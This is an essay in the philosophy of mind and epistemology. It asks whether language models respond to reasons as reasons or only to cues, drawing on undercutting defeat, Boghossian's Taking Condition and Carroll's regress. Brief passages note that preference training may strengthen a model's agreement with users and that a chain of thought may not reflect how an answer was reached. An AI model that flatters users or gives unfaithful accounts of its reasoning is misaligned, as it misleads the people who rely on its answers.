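# Can an artificial agent respond to reasons as reasons, or only to cues?

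## Cues, reasons, and responding to a reason as a reason

People believe and do things for reasons. A doctor prescribes an antibiotic because the infection is bacterial, and a juror doubts a witness because his story has changed twice. Philosophers of action and of knowledge distinguish this from merely reacting. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room cools, but nobody thinks it regards the cold as a reason to do so. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about where between the thermostat and the juror to place rats, chimpanzees, small children and, in the last few years, language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

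A *cue* is a feature of the situation that triggers a response, whether or not it supports that response. A *reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of a belief or an action. The same thing can be both, so the difference is easier to notice when circumstances change. A chatbot that refuses any request containing the word "poison" will turn away a parent who uses the word when asking for help after their child has swallowed detergent, and it may help a poisoner who picks milder words.

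### Three people leave a building

A fire alarm sounds in an office, and three people walk out in ways that an observer outside could not tell apart. Ann leaves because years of drills have trained her to head for the stairs at the sound, without thinking. Ben leaves because everyone around him is leaving. Carol leaves because she takes the alarm to show that there is a fire.

Now suppose the caretaker has told all three that an engineer will test the alarm at ten, and at ten it rings. Ann still gets up, because the alarm sounds the same as before. Ben looks around and does whatever the others do. Carol keeps typing, because an alarm set off by a test does not show that there is a fire.

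When the caretaker told Carol about the test, a fire was still possible, but the bell was no longer evidence of one. Such information is *undercutting evidence*, which removes the support a consideration gave to a conclusion without showing the conclusion to be false. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished it from rebutting evidence, which counts against the conclusion itself, as when a warden checks every floor and finds no fire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives an example of undercutting evidence from a factory. A visitor sees widgets that look red on an assembly line and believes that they are red. The superintendent then tells him that red lamps are shining on them to show up hairline cracks. The widgets may still be red, but the visitor has lost his grounds for thinking so.

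McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, gives a simplified form of Pollock's definition. When believing P is a reason to believe Q, an undercutter is a reason to doubt or deny that P would not be true unless Q were true. If P is "the alarm is ringing" and Q is "there is a fire", the caretaker's news is an undercutter. The bell is normally evidence of a fire because it is far more likely to ring if there is a fire than if there is none. During a test it rings either way, so Carol's confidence in a fire should return to its level before the bell, which is low but above zero. The warden's report would push it lower still. If Carol smells smoke at five past ten, she should go even during a test, since the smell is separate evidence.

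### Why staying put is a symptom and not yet proof

Carol's staying at her desk is what one would expect from somebody who had taken the alarm to show that there was a fire. But conditioning can produce the same behavior. In an arrangement psychologists call negative occasion setting, one stimulus signals that another will not have its usual outcome. *Avoidance learning*, a review of theories of how people and animals learn to avoid harm, gives the example of a sound that comes before a shock unless a light also appears. *SSCC TD*, a paper on a computer model of conditioning, describes how animals in such arrangements learn to suppress their response to one stimulus when the other is present. Suppose Dan's office tests its alarm every Tuesday after a recorded announcement, and the announcement followed by the bell has always meant an undisturbed morning. Dan also stays at his desk, but only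 because the announcement has become a cue that suppresses his response to the bell.

The obvious next step is to vary the undercutter. Dan could learn of the test from a text message, or from seeing an engineer on a ladder holding the alarm's casing, and we could see whether he still stays. He could then learn that the engineer is working on the alarm in the building next door. Carol should get up at that point. The less familiar the news and the more sensibly someone responds to it, the less learned pairings explain the response. But it is hard to say when they no longer explain it at all, especially for an agent with a very long learning history.

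The same difficulty arises in real experiments. Melis and Blakey (2025), in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, discuss a study in which three- and four-year-olds watched two adults name familiar objects, one of whom always named them wrongly (calling a shoe a ball, for example). When the children later saw an unfamiliar object, many preferred the accurate adult's name for it. These children seem to have discounted what the other adult said because of that adult's mistakes, but Melis and Blakey point out that they may simply have come to associate that adult with something going wrong.

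Failing the test doesn't prove much either. Carol may walk out during a test because she distrusts the caretaker, or because her employer disciplines anyone who stays inside.

Philosophers also disagree about whether undercutting evidence can defeat a belief only if the thinker has a belief about what that belief rests on. Sturgeon, in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, discusses a pollster who finds that 87% of the Texans in a sample say they will vote Republican, concludes that roughly 87% of Texans will, and then learns that the respondents picked their answers by tossing coins. McGrath reports that Sturgeon ultimately takes all such cases to involve beliefs about the sources of one's beliefs. McGrath agrees about beliefs that come straight from experience but disagrees about inference. He argues that the news about the coins undermines the pollster's inference from the sample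 to all Texans whether or not she has ever thought about her own thinking. Carol's step from bell to fire looks like an inference, so if McGrath is right, her belief can lose its support without her having any view about her own thinking. But his argument concerns when a belief stops being justified, not what a person must think in order to notice. Melis and Blakey require more for that. They hold that to suspend judgement because a source is unreliable, a person must identify what the source told her as evidence and assess it as likely to mislead.

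### The reasons there are and the reasons people act on

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes two kinds of reason. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. A *motivating reason* is the consideration for which someone in fact acts. The two coincide when there is a real fire in the basement, since the fire counts in favour of leaving and Carol leaves for that reason.

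The reason that favours an act can also differ from the reason that moves the agent. A chancellor might introduce a sugar tax to increase the profits of her husband's low-sugar drinks company, even though a good reason for the tax is that it will reduce child obesity. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not, so even if infidelity could favour a killing, nothing favours this one. Similarly, when a wiring fault sets off the bell, Carol is moved by a fire that does not exist. Some philosophers would call that fire only an apparent reason, but they agree that she acted on it. Ann, by contrast, did not leave in light of the drills or anything else, though the drills explain why she left.

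*Responding to a reason as a reason* means believing or acting because one takes a consideration to support doing so. One can be mistaken in taking it that way, as Othello is. Philosophers disagree about what taking a consideration this way involves. Some treat it as a belief that the consideration is a reason, others as something closer to perception, in which the consideration simply strikes one as favouring the action. In an example the encyclopedia adapts from Warren Quinn, a man turns on a radio from a brute disposition to do so and sees nothing to be said for having it on. Since he takes nothing to favour the action, he does not seem to be acting for a reason. Critics answer that animals and young children may act for reasons although they lack the concepts to think of anything as favouring what they do.

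### Three grades of response

Ann reacts to a feature, and would react the same way whether or not it supported leaving. A more capable agent reacts reliably to what is in fact a reason. It leaves when the bell makes a fire likely, stays during tests, and gets up again when it smells smoke, all without taking one thing to support another. Carol responds to the reason as a reason. From outside, the more capable agent's behavior and Carol's can look alike for a very long time, which is the deeper cause of the trouble with the undercutting test.

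In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) examines the gap between reliable reaction and Carol's case. He argues that some purposive actions occur because they are in fact reasonable, while others occur because "the agents take their actions to be reasonable". He calls the first kind information-based but unreflective. His example is someone who sees the last bus about to go and starts running. Quite possibly she had no view about whether she was running to reach the bus before it left or to get the driver to see her and wait. There were good reasons to run, and without them she would not have run, but she was not aware of them as her reasons. Someone who acts for reasons in Butterfill's fuller sense need not rehearse them beforehand either, but she knows that she could explain herself if she had to.

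A reason can explain an action even if the agent is not aware of it as a reason, according to an account Butterfill borrows from philosophers who explain action by its function. In one example, Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. On the functional account, whatever Ashwin thinks about the matter, Sarah's liking lilies is among his reasons if buying them normally achieves his purpose only on condition that she likes them. On the rival account, her liking lilies is his reason because he acts on his awareness of it. Philosophers usually treat these as competing theories of a single thing, but Butterfill thinks that each is true of a different kind of action.

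Butterfill's evidence that unreflective action is more than a trained response comes from Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine's work with rats. In his simplified version, a rat learns to press a lever for sugar solution. The experimenters then make it ill so that it becomes averse to the solution, and keep it away from both the lever and the solution. When the rat returns to the lever, it presses as vigorously as a rat that still likes sugar. Once the solution arrives, it backs away and soon stops pressing. Butterfill argues that if the aversion worked directly on the pressing, the rat should have pressed little from the start. It behaves as if it wanted the sugar until it found out otherwise, yet rats seem unlikely to think about reasons. The argument is not conclusive, because a plain habit would also survive the illness, and Butterfill allows that somebody may find an associative explanation.

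He supports the opposite claim, that awareness of reasons changes what people do, with the example of Tom, who overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger Ayesha although he knows that bad driving will not impress her. Tom has a purpose and fails by his own standard. If reasons were only the conditions under which actions like his normally succeed, they would always favour the action, and Tom could not be irrational in overtaking. The argument relies heavily on this one example. A defender of the functional account could reply that Tom has one mechanism for showing off and another for predicting Ayesha's opinion, and that the two are in conflict.

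### When the input is other people

Ben's leaving because others leave may be a response to evidence, though it looked like the least thoughtful response in the office. His colleagues may have smelt smoke or had a call from the floor below, in which case their leaving is evidence. It may also put pressure on him, because sitting alone in an emptying room feels foolish. We can distinguish the two with undercutting evidence, such as telling Ben that his colleagues are actors instructed to walk out at the bell. If he was treating their leaving as evidence, he can sit down again, but learning this would do little to reduce the awkwardness of sitting alone.

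Other people affect whether someone evacuates when a fire alarm sounds. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, tested 150 people one at a time with a single fire alarm, some in a physical room and some in a virtual copy of it. Compared with a control group, participants were more likely to evacuate with an active bystander and less likely to with a passive one. In either case, they could have treated the bystander's behavior as evidence about the danger or felt pressure to conform. Among students surveyed for *The Role of Social Influence on How Residence Hall Inhabitants Respond*, a quarter reported ignoring alarms, and all said they were very likely to check what others were doing. Checking is a sensible way to gather information for someone who has sat through many false alarms.

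*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, reports an attempt to distinguish responding to reasons from responding to cues in animals. Each of 22 chimpanzees chose between two places where food might be hidden, then saw a competitor choose the other place. The chimpanzees switched more often when the competitor had strong evidence and they had none than when the reverse was true. This is consistent with treating the competitor's choice as evidence, but the chimpanzee's own evidence varied along with the competitor's. An animal that simply kept its choice whenever it had evidence of its own would produce the same difference.

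### What goes into a language model

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, developers run a huge amount of text through it. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly so that the token that actually came next would have been a little more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model is good at *pattern completion*, which means producing the continuation that past examples and the present context make likely. Because much of the text records people arguing and explaining, the likely continuation of a set of premises is often the conclusion that follows from them.

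Developers then train the model on its own answers. In one common method, people mark which of two answers they prefer, and a second model learns to predict those preferences. Its score is a *reward signal*, a number that training uses to make the behaviour that produced it more or less likely. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often produce the number by checking the result or running the code. The number does not record why an answer was good. If raters tend to favour answers that agree with them, training will strengthen agreement along with accuracy. As in Ben's case, it is then unclear whether the model treats the user's opinion as evidence or only responds to it as a feature that used to precede reward.

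Many models also write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Each word becomes part of the context for the words that follow, so the chain of thought can change the answer. It can also look sound but have had little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer.

If a chatbot is told that the alarm is ringing and that an engineer is testing it, it will very probably advise staying put and explain why. This matches Carol's behaviour and her explanation. But the chatbot's training text contained many examples of alarms, tests and explanations, so it could also be doing what Dan does on a huge scale.

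Recent papers interpret this sort of performance in opposite ways, and two of them cite the same theory, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of responsiveness to reasons. *Against Coercion* (2026) requires only a mechanism that, in at least some alternative situation, would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. It suggests that current models arguably show some of this already, since they could not deal with demanding users without tracking those users' reasons. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) considers an objection based on the same theory and replies that models of the current design do not "evaluate reasons, recognize them as such, or endorse their outputs as commitments". *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes the sceptics' complaint as one about acting for reasons rather than merely in accordance with them, but holds that the standing people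 give a system within their practices matters more.

These papers disagree less about what the models do than about what, if anything, an agent needs beyond reliable guidance by the right considerations to respond to a reason as a reason. Some philosophers think such guidance is enough. Paul Boghossian requires that a thinker take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. Others require self-consciousness or, following Wilfrid Sellars, a place in a practice of giving and asking for reasons.

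## The view that inferring means taking the premises to support the conclusion

A man wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained last night then the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, asks what makes this an inference rather than three thoughts in a row. He thinks the man must take his premises to support his conclusion, and must draw it "because of that fact". Boghossian calls this the Taking Condition. Someone who sees that the premises support the conclusion, but believes the conclusion only because a friend told him it was true, has not inferred it.

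Boghossian intends the condition to distinguish inference from association. An example from Alvin Plantinga shows that a premise can cause someone to believe a conclusion without his inferring it. A man's belief that he sees Aline makes him drop his coffee, the coffee stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. He did not infer this from his belief that he sees Aline. The indirect causal route might explain why, so Boghossian adds an example with a direct one. Whenever a certain depressive judges that he is having fun, he immediately judges that there is so much suffering in the world. He does not infer the second judgment from the first either. According to Boghossian, this is because he does not take his having fun to support any conclusion about suffering.

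The idea comes from the logician Gottlob Frege, who described inferring as judging something because one is aware of other truths that justify it. Boghossian loosens this by allowing that the premises may be false and that they may fail to support the conclusion, since people often reason badly and bad reasoning still counts as reasoning.

Boghossian puts more weight on a different argument in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility* (Boghossian 2019). We hold people responsible for how they reason, and a hasty conclusion counts against a person's rationality, but we do not hold people responsible for a thought that merely follows another. Nor do we blame someone because two equal lines look unequal to her in the Müller-Lyer illusion, although she ought not to fall for the illusion once she knows about it. Boghossian explains the difference by treating inferring as something a person does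 with the aim of working out what her beliefs support. Taking the premises to support the conclusion is her view of how to achieve that aim. He sees no other obvious way for inference to be an action, though he does not claim that there is none.

### Carroll's notebook

This view has difficulty saying what taking is. The obvious candidate is a further belief that the premises support the conclusion. Lewis Carroll published a dialogue in 1895 that shows why this belief can't be one more premise.

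In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Carroll has the two characters discuss a small piece of Euclid:

- (A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to one another.
- (B) These two sides of a triangle are each equal to a third thing.
- (Z) So these two sides are equal to one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true. He challenges Achilles to force him, logically, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant the missing conditional, and the Tortoise does so once Achilles has written it in his notebook as C. But he must now accept Z only if it is true that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He grants that as well, as D, and then asks for E. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing, and by the Tortoise's count they have reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.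 Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in an introduction to the dialogue, report that nobody responded to it in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

The same thing happens with the rain. The man's inference is an instance of *modus ponens*, the rule that allows one to go from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q":

1. There was rain in the night.
2. If there was rain in the night, the streets are wet.
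3. So the streets are wet.

Suppose he must also believe that 1 and 2 support 3 (T1), and suppose he uses T1 as a premise. His inference now has three premises, and the Taking Condition applies to it too. So he must also believe that 1, 2 and T1 together support 3 (T2), and then he needs T3, and so on without end, so he never finishes the inference or chooses his shoes.

The usual lesson is that a rule of inference is a different kind of thing from a premise. A theorem-proving program, for example, keeps a list of the formulas it has proved, and modus ponens is part of the code that adds new formulas to the list. If a programmer moved the rule out of the code and into the list, the list would be longer, but the program could no longer add to it.

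### Taking as a belief in the background

A defender of the condition can therefore treat T1 as a background belief rather than a premise. Boghossian asks how the two could differ. Presumably the conclusion is based on the premise and not on the background belief. But an account of inference was supposed to explain what it is for a conclusion to be based on something.

The background belief also has to be reasonable, or it could hardly make the inference reasonable. To believe T1 reasonably, it seems that the man would have to recognise that 1, 2 and 3 fit a valid pattern and conclude that these premises support this conclusion. That is another inference, which needs its own taking. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, calls this the ingress regress, because it concerns how a thinker gets into the state of taking. The egress regress concerns how she gets from that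 state to the conclusion. If she takes something general to be true, such as that premises of this form support conclusions of that form, she still has to apply it to the particular case, and applying it looks like inferring.

Children's reasoning is also a problem for this version. In Boghossian's example, Luke is playing hide-and-seek and sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. Luke thinks Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke seems to be reasoning, but it is doubtful that he has beliefs about premises and what they justify.

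Hlobil (2019), in *Inferring by Attaching Force*, adds an objection from testimony to the view that taking is only a belief. Suppose a student knows some axioms, and a mathematician she trusts tells her that they support a certain theorem. She now believes this, but she still cannot infer the theorem from the axioms in one step, because she does not see the connection. She can reason that the theorem must be true because the mathematician says it follows, but that is a different inference with an extra premise. If taking were only a belief, she would already have it from the mathematician's testimony.

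### Taking as an intuition

Perhaps taking the premises to support the conclusion is an intuition rather than a belief. An intuition in this sense is an intellectual seeming, such as the impression that there must be more whole numbers than even ones, which persists even after we learn that there are not. A seeming can justify a belief without needing justification itself, so the regress never starts. In 2012 Boghossian thought this proposal better than the one based on belief, but he rejected it because the thinker would still need to apply the intuition.

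By 2018 he had changed his mind. He now describes taking as a belief-like state that, in basic cases, a thinker can enter only through intuition, not testimony, which addresses the cases of the student and the mathematician. To address egress, he gives the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. This general intention controls the player's stroke without his inferring anything.

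Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, thinks the tennis player does infer. The player believes that the ball is coming to his left, and without that belief he would not have formed the intention to hit a backhand now. His belief and his standing intention combine just as premises do in modus ponens. He has no time to think it through consciously, but Smithies sees no reason inference must be conscious. Boghossian could answer that the stroke is not an inference because it involves no taking, but that would assume the condition he is defending. So the example does not establish that a general state can guide a particular thought without inference, though Smithies does not claim to have shown that this is impossible.

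Hlobil objects that intuitions commit a thinker to too little. One of the Müller-Lyer lines seems longer, yet it isn't irrational to believe that they are equal. But he argues that it is always irrational to infer something while believing that the inference is bad. If taking were a seeming, a thinker could rationally disbelieve it, as with the illusion. Boghossian's belief-like state may avoid this objection, but then he needs to say more about what that state is.

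### Taking as following a rule

In 2012 Boghossian preferred to say that inferring is following a rule. Suppose someone has a policy of answering every email that calls for an answer as soon as it arrives. They treat the arrival of such an email as a reason to reply, so following the rule already seems to include taking something to be a reason. Rules also explain why the ability to infer is so general. Most people who are told that a Malament-Hogarth space-time has no Cauchy surface, and that x is a Malament-Hogarth space-time, can conclude that x has no Cauchy surface without knowing what the terms mean. They did not learn this inference separately from the one about rain.

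Following a rule is more than happening to conform to it. A rule is abstract, so it can affect what I do only if some state of mine represents it. I know that the rule is to answer such emails at once, I see that this is such an email, and I conclude that I should answer it at once, which is itself an inference. If all inference is rule-following, and all rule-following needs an inference, then every inference needs another one before it, and nobody can ever begin to infer.

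The natural way out is to drop the state that represents the rule. On this proposal, to follow modus ponens is just to be disposed to conclude "q" on judging "p" and "if p, then q". Boghossian thinks this abandons rule-following instead of explaining it. One reason comes from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. Our dispositions are finite, but modus ponens covers arguments of any length. A bent rule could agree with modus ponens on every argument a person could ever get through and then depart from it. Her dispositions would fit both rules equally well, so they cannot make it the case that she follows one and not the other. The other reason is about guidance. My following modus ponens is supposed to explain why I am disposed to draw the conclusion about the streets, and a disposition cannot explain itself. The depressive also has a bare disposition to have one thought after another.

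Boghossian is willing to set aside Kripke's problem and grant that there is a fact about which rule a person has internalised, but he still cannot see how the rule guides her. Appealing to an unconscious mechanism does not help him, because he wants to explain reasoning in which the person is aware, or can become aware, of why she draws her conclusion. He ends up treating rule-following as unanalysable, and he suggests that reasoning may be as hard as consciousness to fit into a scientific picture of the world. This stops the regress but leaves us with no account to check doubtful cases against.

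Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, thinks that Boghossian gave up on dispositions too soon. On his account, to follow a rule is to act on a disposition both to respond in a certain way and to have that response seem right relative to the rule. Seeming right is an attitude open to correction rather than a feeling. If the person checked her response and it no longer seemed right, she would give it up. Someone who answers "125" when asked for 68 + 57 has something to check, unlike someone who says "125" when asked to pick any number. A person who believes a conclusion through a disposition of this kind, Broome says, implicitly takes the premises to support it. She needs no thoughts about reasons, just as people who avoid the lines on the pavement follow a rule even though they may think themselves silly for doing so.

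This is the most promising of the rule-following versions because it specifies what to look for. But it does not solve Kripke's problem, because nobody's dispositions to check extend to arguments of unlimited length either. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, also doubt that what Broome describes counts as "taking". In their view, his notion of seeming right is so weak that it shows at most that the reasoner does not regard her premises as failing to support her conclusion.

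### Taking as part of the inference

All these versions treat taking the premises to support the conclusion as something separate that has to be connected to the conclusion. Hlobil proposes to remove this separation. Someone who judges that it rained attaches a certain force to a proposition, and needs no second thought to turn the proposition into a judgement. Similarly, he suggests, someone who infers attaches *inferential force* to the premises and conclusion together, and in doing so takes the inference to be good.

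But Hlobil defends only the first half of Boghossian's condition, that a thinker takes her premises to support her conclusion. He leaves out the second half, that she draws the conclusion because of this. McHugh and Way call the remaining claim the *Consequence Condition*, which says that inferring q from p entails taking p to support q. It allows that we take the premises to support the conclusion in virtue of inferring it from them. This makes it substantially weaker than Boghossian's condition. If the man with the wet streets counts as taking the rain to support his conclusion only because he has inferred the conclusion from it, then the taking cannot be what made his thought an inference, and we still have to explain how he differs from the depressive.

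Marcus, in *Inference as Consciousness of Necessity*, tries to keep the "because" and still avoid the regress. He first argues that anyone who understands a contradiction such as "it's raining and it's not raining" well enough to believe it already knows that it can't be true, so she doesn't need a further belief that its two halves conflict. Similarly, he argues, understanding the premises of a simple inference can be enough to explain why someone draws the conclusion. If so, the Tortoise must be joking or confused. Barry Stroud had considered a similar strategy and rejected it, arguing that having a concept never requires having any specific belief. Marcus disagrees, but even if he is right, his proposal suits deduction best. Carol, who took the fire alarm to show that there was a fire, had to learn what alarms indicate, and it is hard to see how understanding the sentence "the bell is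 ringing" could have told her.

### The case for dropping the condition

Wright (2013), in his *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, argues that the regress should make us give up the condition. The condition requires a thinker who infers to have some state that registers that the premises support the conclusion. If the state's content is general, she must apply it, and applying it is an inference. If its content is specific to this one inference, she needs a new state for each of the endless inferences she is able to make, and it seems she could only get them by inferring them from something general. Appealing to unconscious mechanisms doesn't help, since a finite mechanism can't complete an infinite series of steps either. The regress stops only if some state can guide a transition without anything registering that the transition is in order. Wright asks why, if we must allow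 such transitions somewhere, inference shouldn't be one of them.

Wright's own *Simple Proposal* is that a thinker infers q from p when he accepts p and moves to accept q for the reason that he accepts p. He compares this to ordinary action, such as a woman heading for the kitchen because she wants a beer and believes there is a six-pack in the fridge. Her desire and her belief are her reasons, but she need not also think that they are good ones, and she doesn't consult a rule telling her to do what she believes will satisfy her desires. If someone routinely failed to act that way, we would have no grounds for thinking she had those beliefs and desires. Wright suggests that basic rules of inference govern thought in the same way, so Luke need not accept any rule of logic to reason about the bicycle. He admits two gaps in the proposal. The first is that people regularly make some invalid inferences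 (if it rained, the streets are wet; it did not rain; so they are not wet), and a bad pattern can hardly be part of what it takes to have beliefs. The second, which he thinks is the real problem, is that he has no account of what it is to act for one reason rather than another.

McHugh and Way separate taking from *treating*. Someone who sits down on a crate treats it as strong enough to hold him, and he may never have had a thought about its strength. They accept that anyone who infers treats the premises as supporting the conclusion. What they deny is that she must represent them as doing so, and they set out several claims that are easy to run together:

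| Condition | What it says about inferring q from p |
|---|---|
| Taking Condition | The thinker takes p to support q, and concludes q because of that |
| Consequence Condition | The thinker takes p to support q |
| Commitment Condition | The thinker is committed to taking p to support q, whether or not she does |
| Negative Condition | The thinker does not take p *not* to support q |

They then reject the argument that the Taking Condition solves the problem of association. As Boghossian himself concedes, the taking would have to cause the conclusion "in the right way", and an account of the right way will probably explain why the depressive is not inferring without any mention of taking. Smithies makes the same point with an example in which the depressive mistakenly takes his fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, and this causes him, by association, to believe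 that he is the King of Spain. If association can produce that belief, it can also produce the belief about suffering from the same starting point. He would then have the premise, the taking and the conclusion without having inferred anything.

The argument from agency leads to a regress of its own. If doing something with an aim requires believing that it serves the aim, then every inference needs prior practical reasoning about whether to make it. But practical reasoning also has an aim, so it would need further practical reasoning before it, and so on.

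Boghossian also argues that the condition explains why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem straight from the basic axioms of arithmetic, because no ordinary person could take the axioms to support it without seeing a proof. McHugh and Way reply that whatever stops people from taking the axioms to support the theorem could just as well stop them from inferring it. Boghossian says taking also distinguishes a mathematician, who means her inference to be watertight, from a scientist who is content with a probable conclusion. McHugh and Way agree about those two people but point out that many reasoners have no view on whether their premises guarantee the conclusion or only make it probable.

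The remaining argument is harder to dismiss. As Hlobil noted in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, something is badly wrong with saying "it rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so". Boghossian explains this by saying that the speaker takes the rain to support her conclusion and then denies that it does. McHugh and Way think the combination is irrational in its own right. They compare it to believing something while also believing that there is no reason to believe it. This is just as odd, but we can't explain it by saying that every belief comes with a further belief that there is a reason for it, because each of us would then need infinitely many beliefs.

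Hlobil rejects McHugh and Way's explanation. He adds that even if a child has no concept of support, her inference conflicts with the opinion of anyone who says that her premises do not support her conclusion, and he thinks the explanation should be the same as in the adult's case. Yet on his account, a thinker takes an inference to be good when doubting it would be plainly irrational from her own point of view. That is close to the Commitment Condition, which McHugh and Way accept, so the two sides differ less on this point than the titles of their papers suggest.

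Smithies offers cases in which people seem to infer without taking their premises to support their conclusion. You go to bed wondering whether your friend will cancel tomorrow's bike ride, given the forecast of rain, and wake up knowing that he will. A toddler hears the front door and says "Dada!" Boghossian replies to a similar example that a sudden conviction is an intuition with a causal history, not the result of an inference. Smithies answers that the history matters to whether you know. If your belief about the forecast had been a guess, you would not know that the ride was off, so that belief helps justify your conclusion as well as cause it.

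Boghossian's main defence is that taking is often tacit. When people first get an iPhone, they follow explicit instructions to unlock it, and later they unlock it while thinking about other things. He argues that the instructions still guide them, since they go back to them when something fails. He conjectures that children acquire a general notion of one thing following from another at about three or four, along with the distinction between appearance and reality. The toddler at the door is younger. The phone comparison also fits Luke poorly, because he never had explicit instructions in logic that could later become tacit. Smithies observes that beliefs about support sometimes come from our inferences. We may decide that an argument is good by supposing its premises and finding ourselves ready to draw its conclusion.

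The remaining argument appeals to responsibility. We criticise people for refusing without good reason to believe their own eyes, although Boghossian agrees that perceptual beliefs involve no taking. So we can be answerable for a belief without having taken anything to support it. Smithies suggests that answerability depends on being able to reflect on one's reasons, even if one doesn't do so in each inference. Boghossian's condition describes careful, explicit reasoning well, and none of these critics denies that people sometimes reason like that, but the condition looks too strong as a requirement on all inference.

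### What a machine would need

Boghossian briefly excludes "machine inferences" in his 2018 paper, on the grounds that we hold a machine's designers, builders or users responsible, not the machine. If Smithies is right about toddlers, this lack of responsibility is not enough to rule out inference, because toddlers seem to reason even though they are not answerable for their reasoning either.

The versions of taking would set different requirements for a machine. If taking is a belief, the machine must represent the premises as supporting the conclusion, and this representation must help produce the conclusion. Philip Pettit, whom Boghossian quotes, imagines a robot that forms beliefs but cannot ask itself whether one proposition follows from another, and concludes that the robot cannot reason. A language model can write out that question and answer it. But if its chain of thought contains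 the sentence "these premises support the conclusion", that sentence becomes one more premise, like another line in Achilles' notebook. The process that produces the next word from the text so far is not written in the text. A better candidate for the belief would be a state inside the network that represents the support relation, and researchers would have to show that altering this state changes which conclusions the model draws.

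A chatbot will readily cite premises when asked for its reasons, but its answer would not settle whether it inferred its conclusion from them. Boghossian considers the proposal that a thinker has inferred a conclusion if the premises caused it and he would cite them when asked. On this proposal, his readiness to cite them makes them his reasons. Boghossian objects that what someone would say can be very good evidence of his reasons but cannot make them his reasons, because whether a premise helped to produce a conclusion is a matter of causes.

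If taking premises to support a conclusion starts from an intuition, and intuitions are conscious experiences, as Smithies understands them, then a machine without experiences could not infer. Hlobil's version requires a point of view from which doubting the inference would be irrational, and some philosophers think that this takes self-consciousness. Broome requires only that the machine's conclusion seem right relative to a rule, meaning that the machine would withdraw the conclusion if a check went against it. A model that withdraws any answer when the user objects does not qualify, because its answers depend on the user's approval and not on a rule such as modus ponens. A model that drops invalid steps when it checks them and keeps valid ones under pressure comes much closer. Wright and Smithies do not require the machine to represent support, but it would need beliefs, some of which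 were its reasons for others. Functional accounts of inference are attempts to explain what that involves.

The worry about rules applies to any claim that a machine "follows" modus ponens. We can say it of a theorem prover fairly safely, because programmers wrote the rule into it and count any departure as a fault. Nobody wrote modus ponens into a language model. Training adjusted its parameters until its outputs mostly agreed with the rule, but those outputs agree equally well with a bent rule that goes wrong on very long arguments. If the model then fails on a very long argument, it could have made a mistake in following modus ponens or followed the bent rule perfectly. More tests would not tell us which, since any series of tests is finite. Finding the mechanism inside the network would help to predict its errors, but a mechanism is finite too, and we could still ask whether it follows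 a rule or only moves from one state to the next. The same is true of human brains. Boghossian accepts that people follow rules, though he cannot say what following a rule consists in, so he has no analysis of rule-following that a machine could be shown to fail.

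## The view that responding to reasons requires self-consciousness

If someone asks Carol why she is still at her desk while the alarm rings, she can answer "because it's only a test". Smithies thinks this ability makes her answerable for her belief, but he allows that toddlers reason without it. A tradition going back to Immanuel Kant treats this ability as part of reasoning itself. On this view, Carol responds to a reason as a reason only because she can think of her belief as hers and ask what supports it. A creature that could never do this might cope very well with fires and alarms, but nothing would be a reason from its point of view.

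### What kind of self-consciousness

*Self-consciousness* here means the capacity to think of one's beliefs and actions as one's own and as open to the question "why?" A creature can have experiences without it. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, gives the example of a cat that has learned to expect food when it hears a tin opener. The cat has experiences as it waits, but according to Rousse it cannot judge that the sound shows that somebody is preparing food, or ask whether the sound really shows this.

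Keeping track of one's own states is not enough either. A laptop can report that its memory is nearly full, and people sometimes learn about their own minds in a similar way. Marcus, in *The Space of Reasons as Self-Consciousness*, imagines two men who each say "I think my brother is a loser". The first has been considering how his brother ended up in prison. The second has just heard from a friend how badly he treats his brother, and infers that he must think his brother is a loser. Only the first man is giving his opinion of his brother. The second is giving an opinion about himself, and he might call his brother a winner if he considered his brother's life.

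People normally settle whether they believe something by considering whether it is true, without observing themselves. Philosophers call this *transparency*. If you ask Carol whether she believes there is a fire, she thinks about the bell, the engineer and the absence of smoke. *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, a paper about the philosopher Matthew Boyle, describes a pundit who says she believes there will soon be a third world war and is asked how she knows that she believes it. Suppose she replies that she has just answered "yes" to the question about the war, and that this is good evidence of her belief because people's answers usually express their beliefs. Boyle says of this sort of reply that he "should demand to speak to the believer herself".

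Transparency describes how people know their own beliefs, but it does not yet show that anyone needs such knowledge to respond to reasons. Perhaps some creature can consider whether there is a fire but cannot go on to think "so I believe there is one". Kant's successors have tried to show that such a creature is impossible.

### Kant's "I think"

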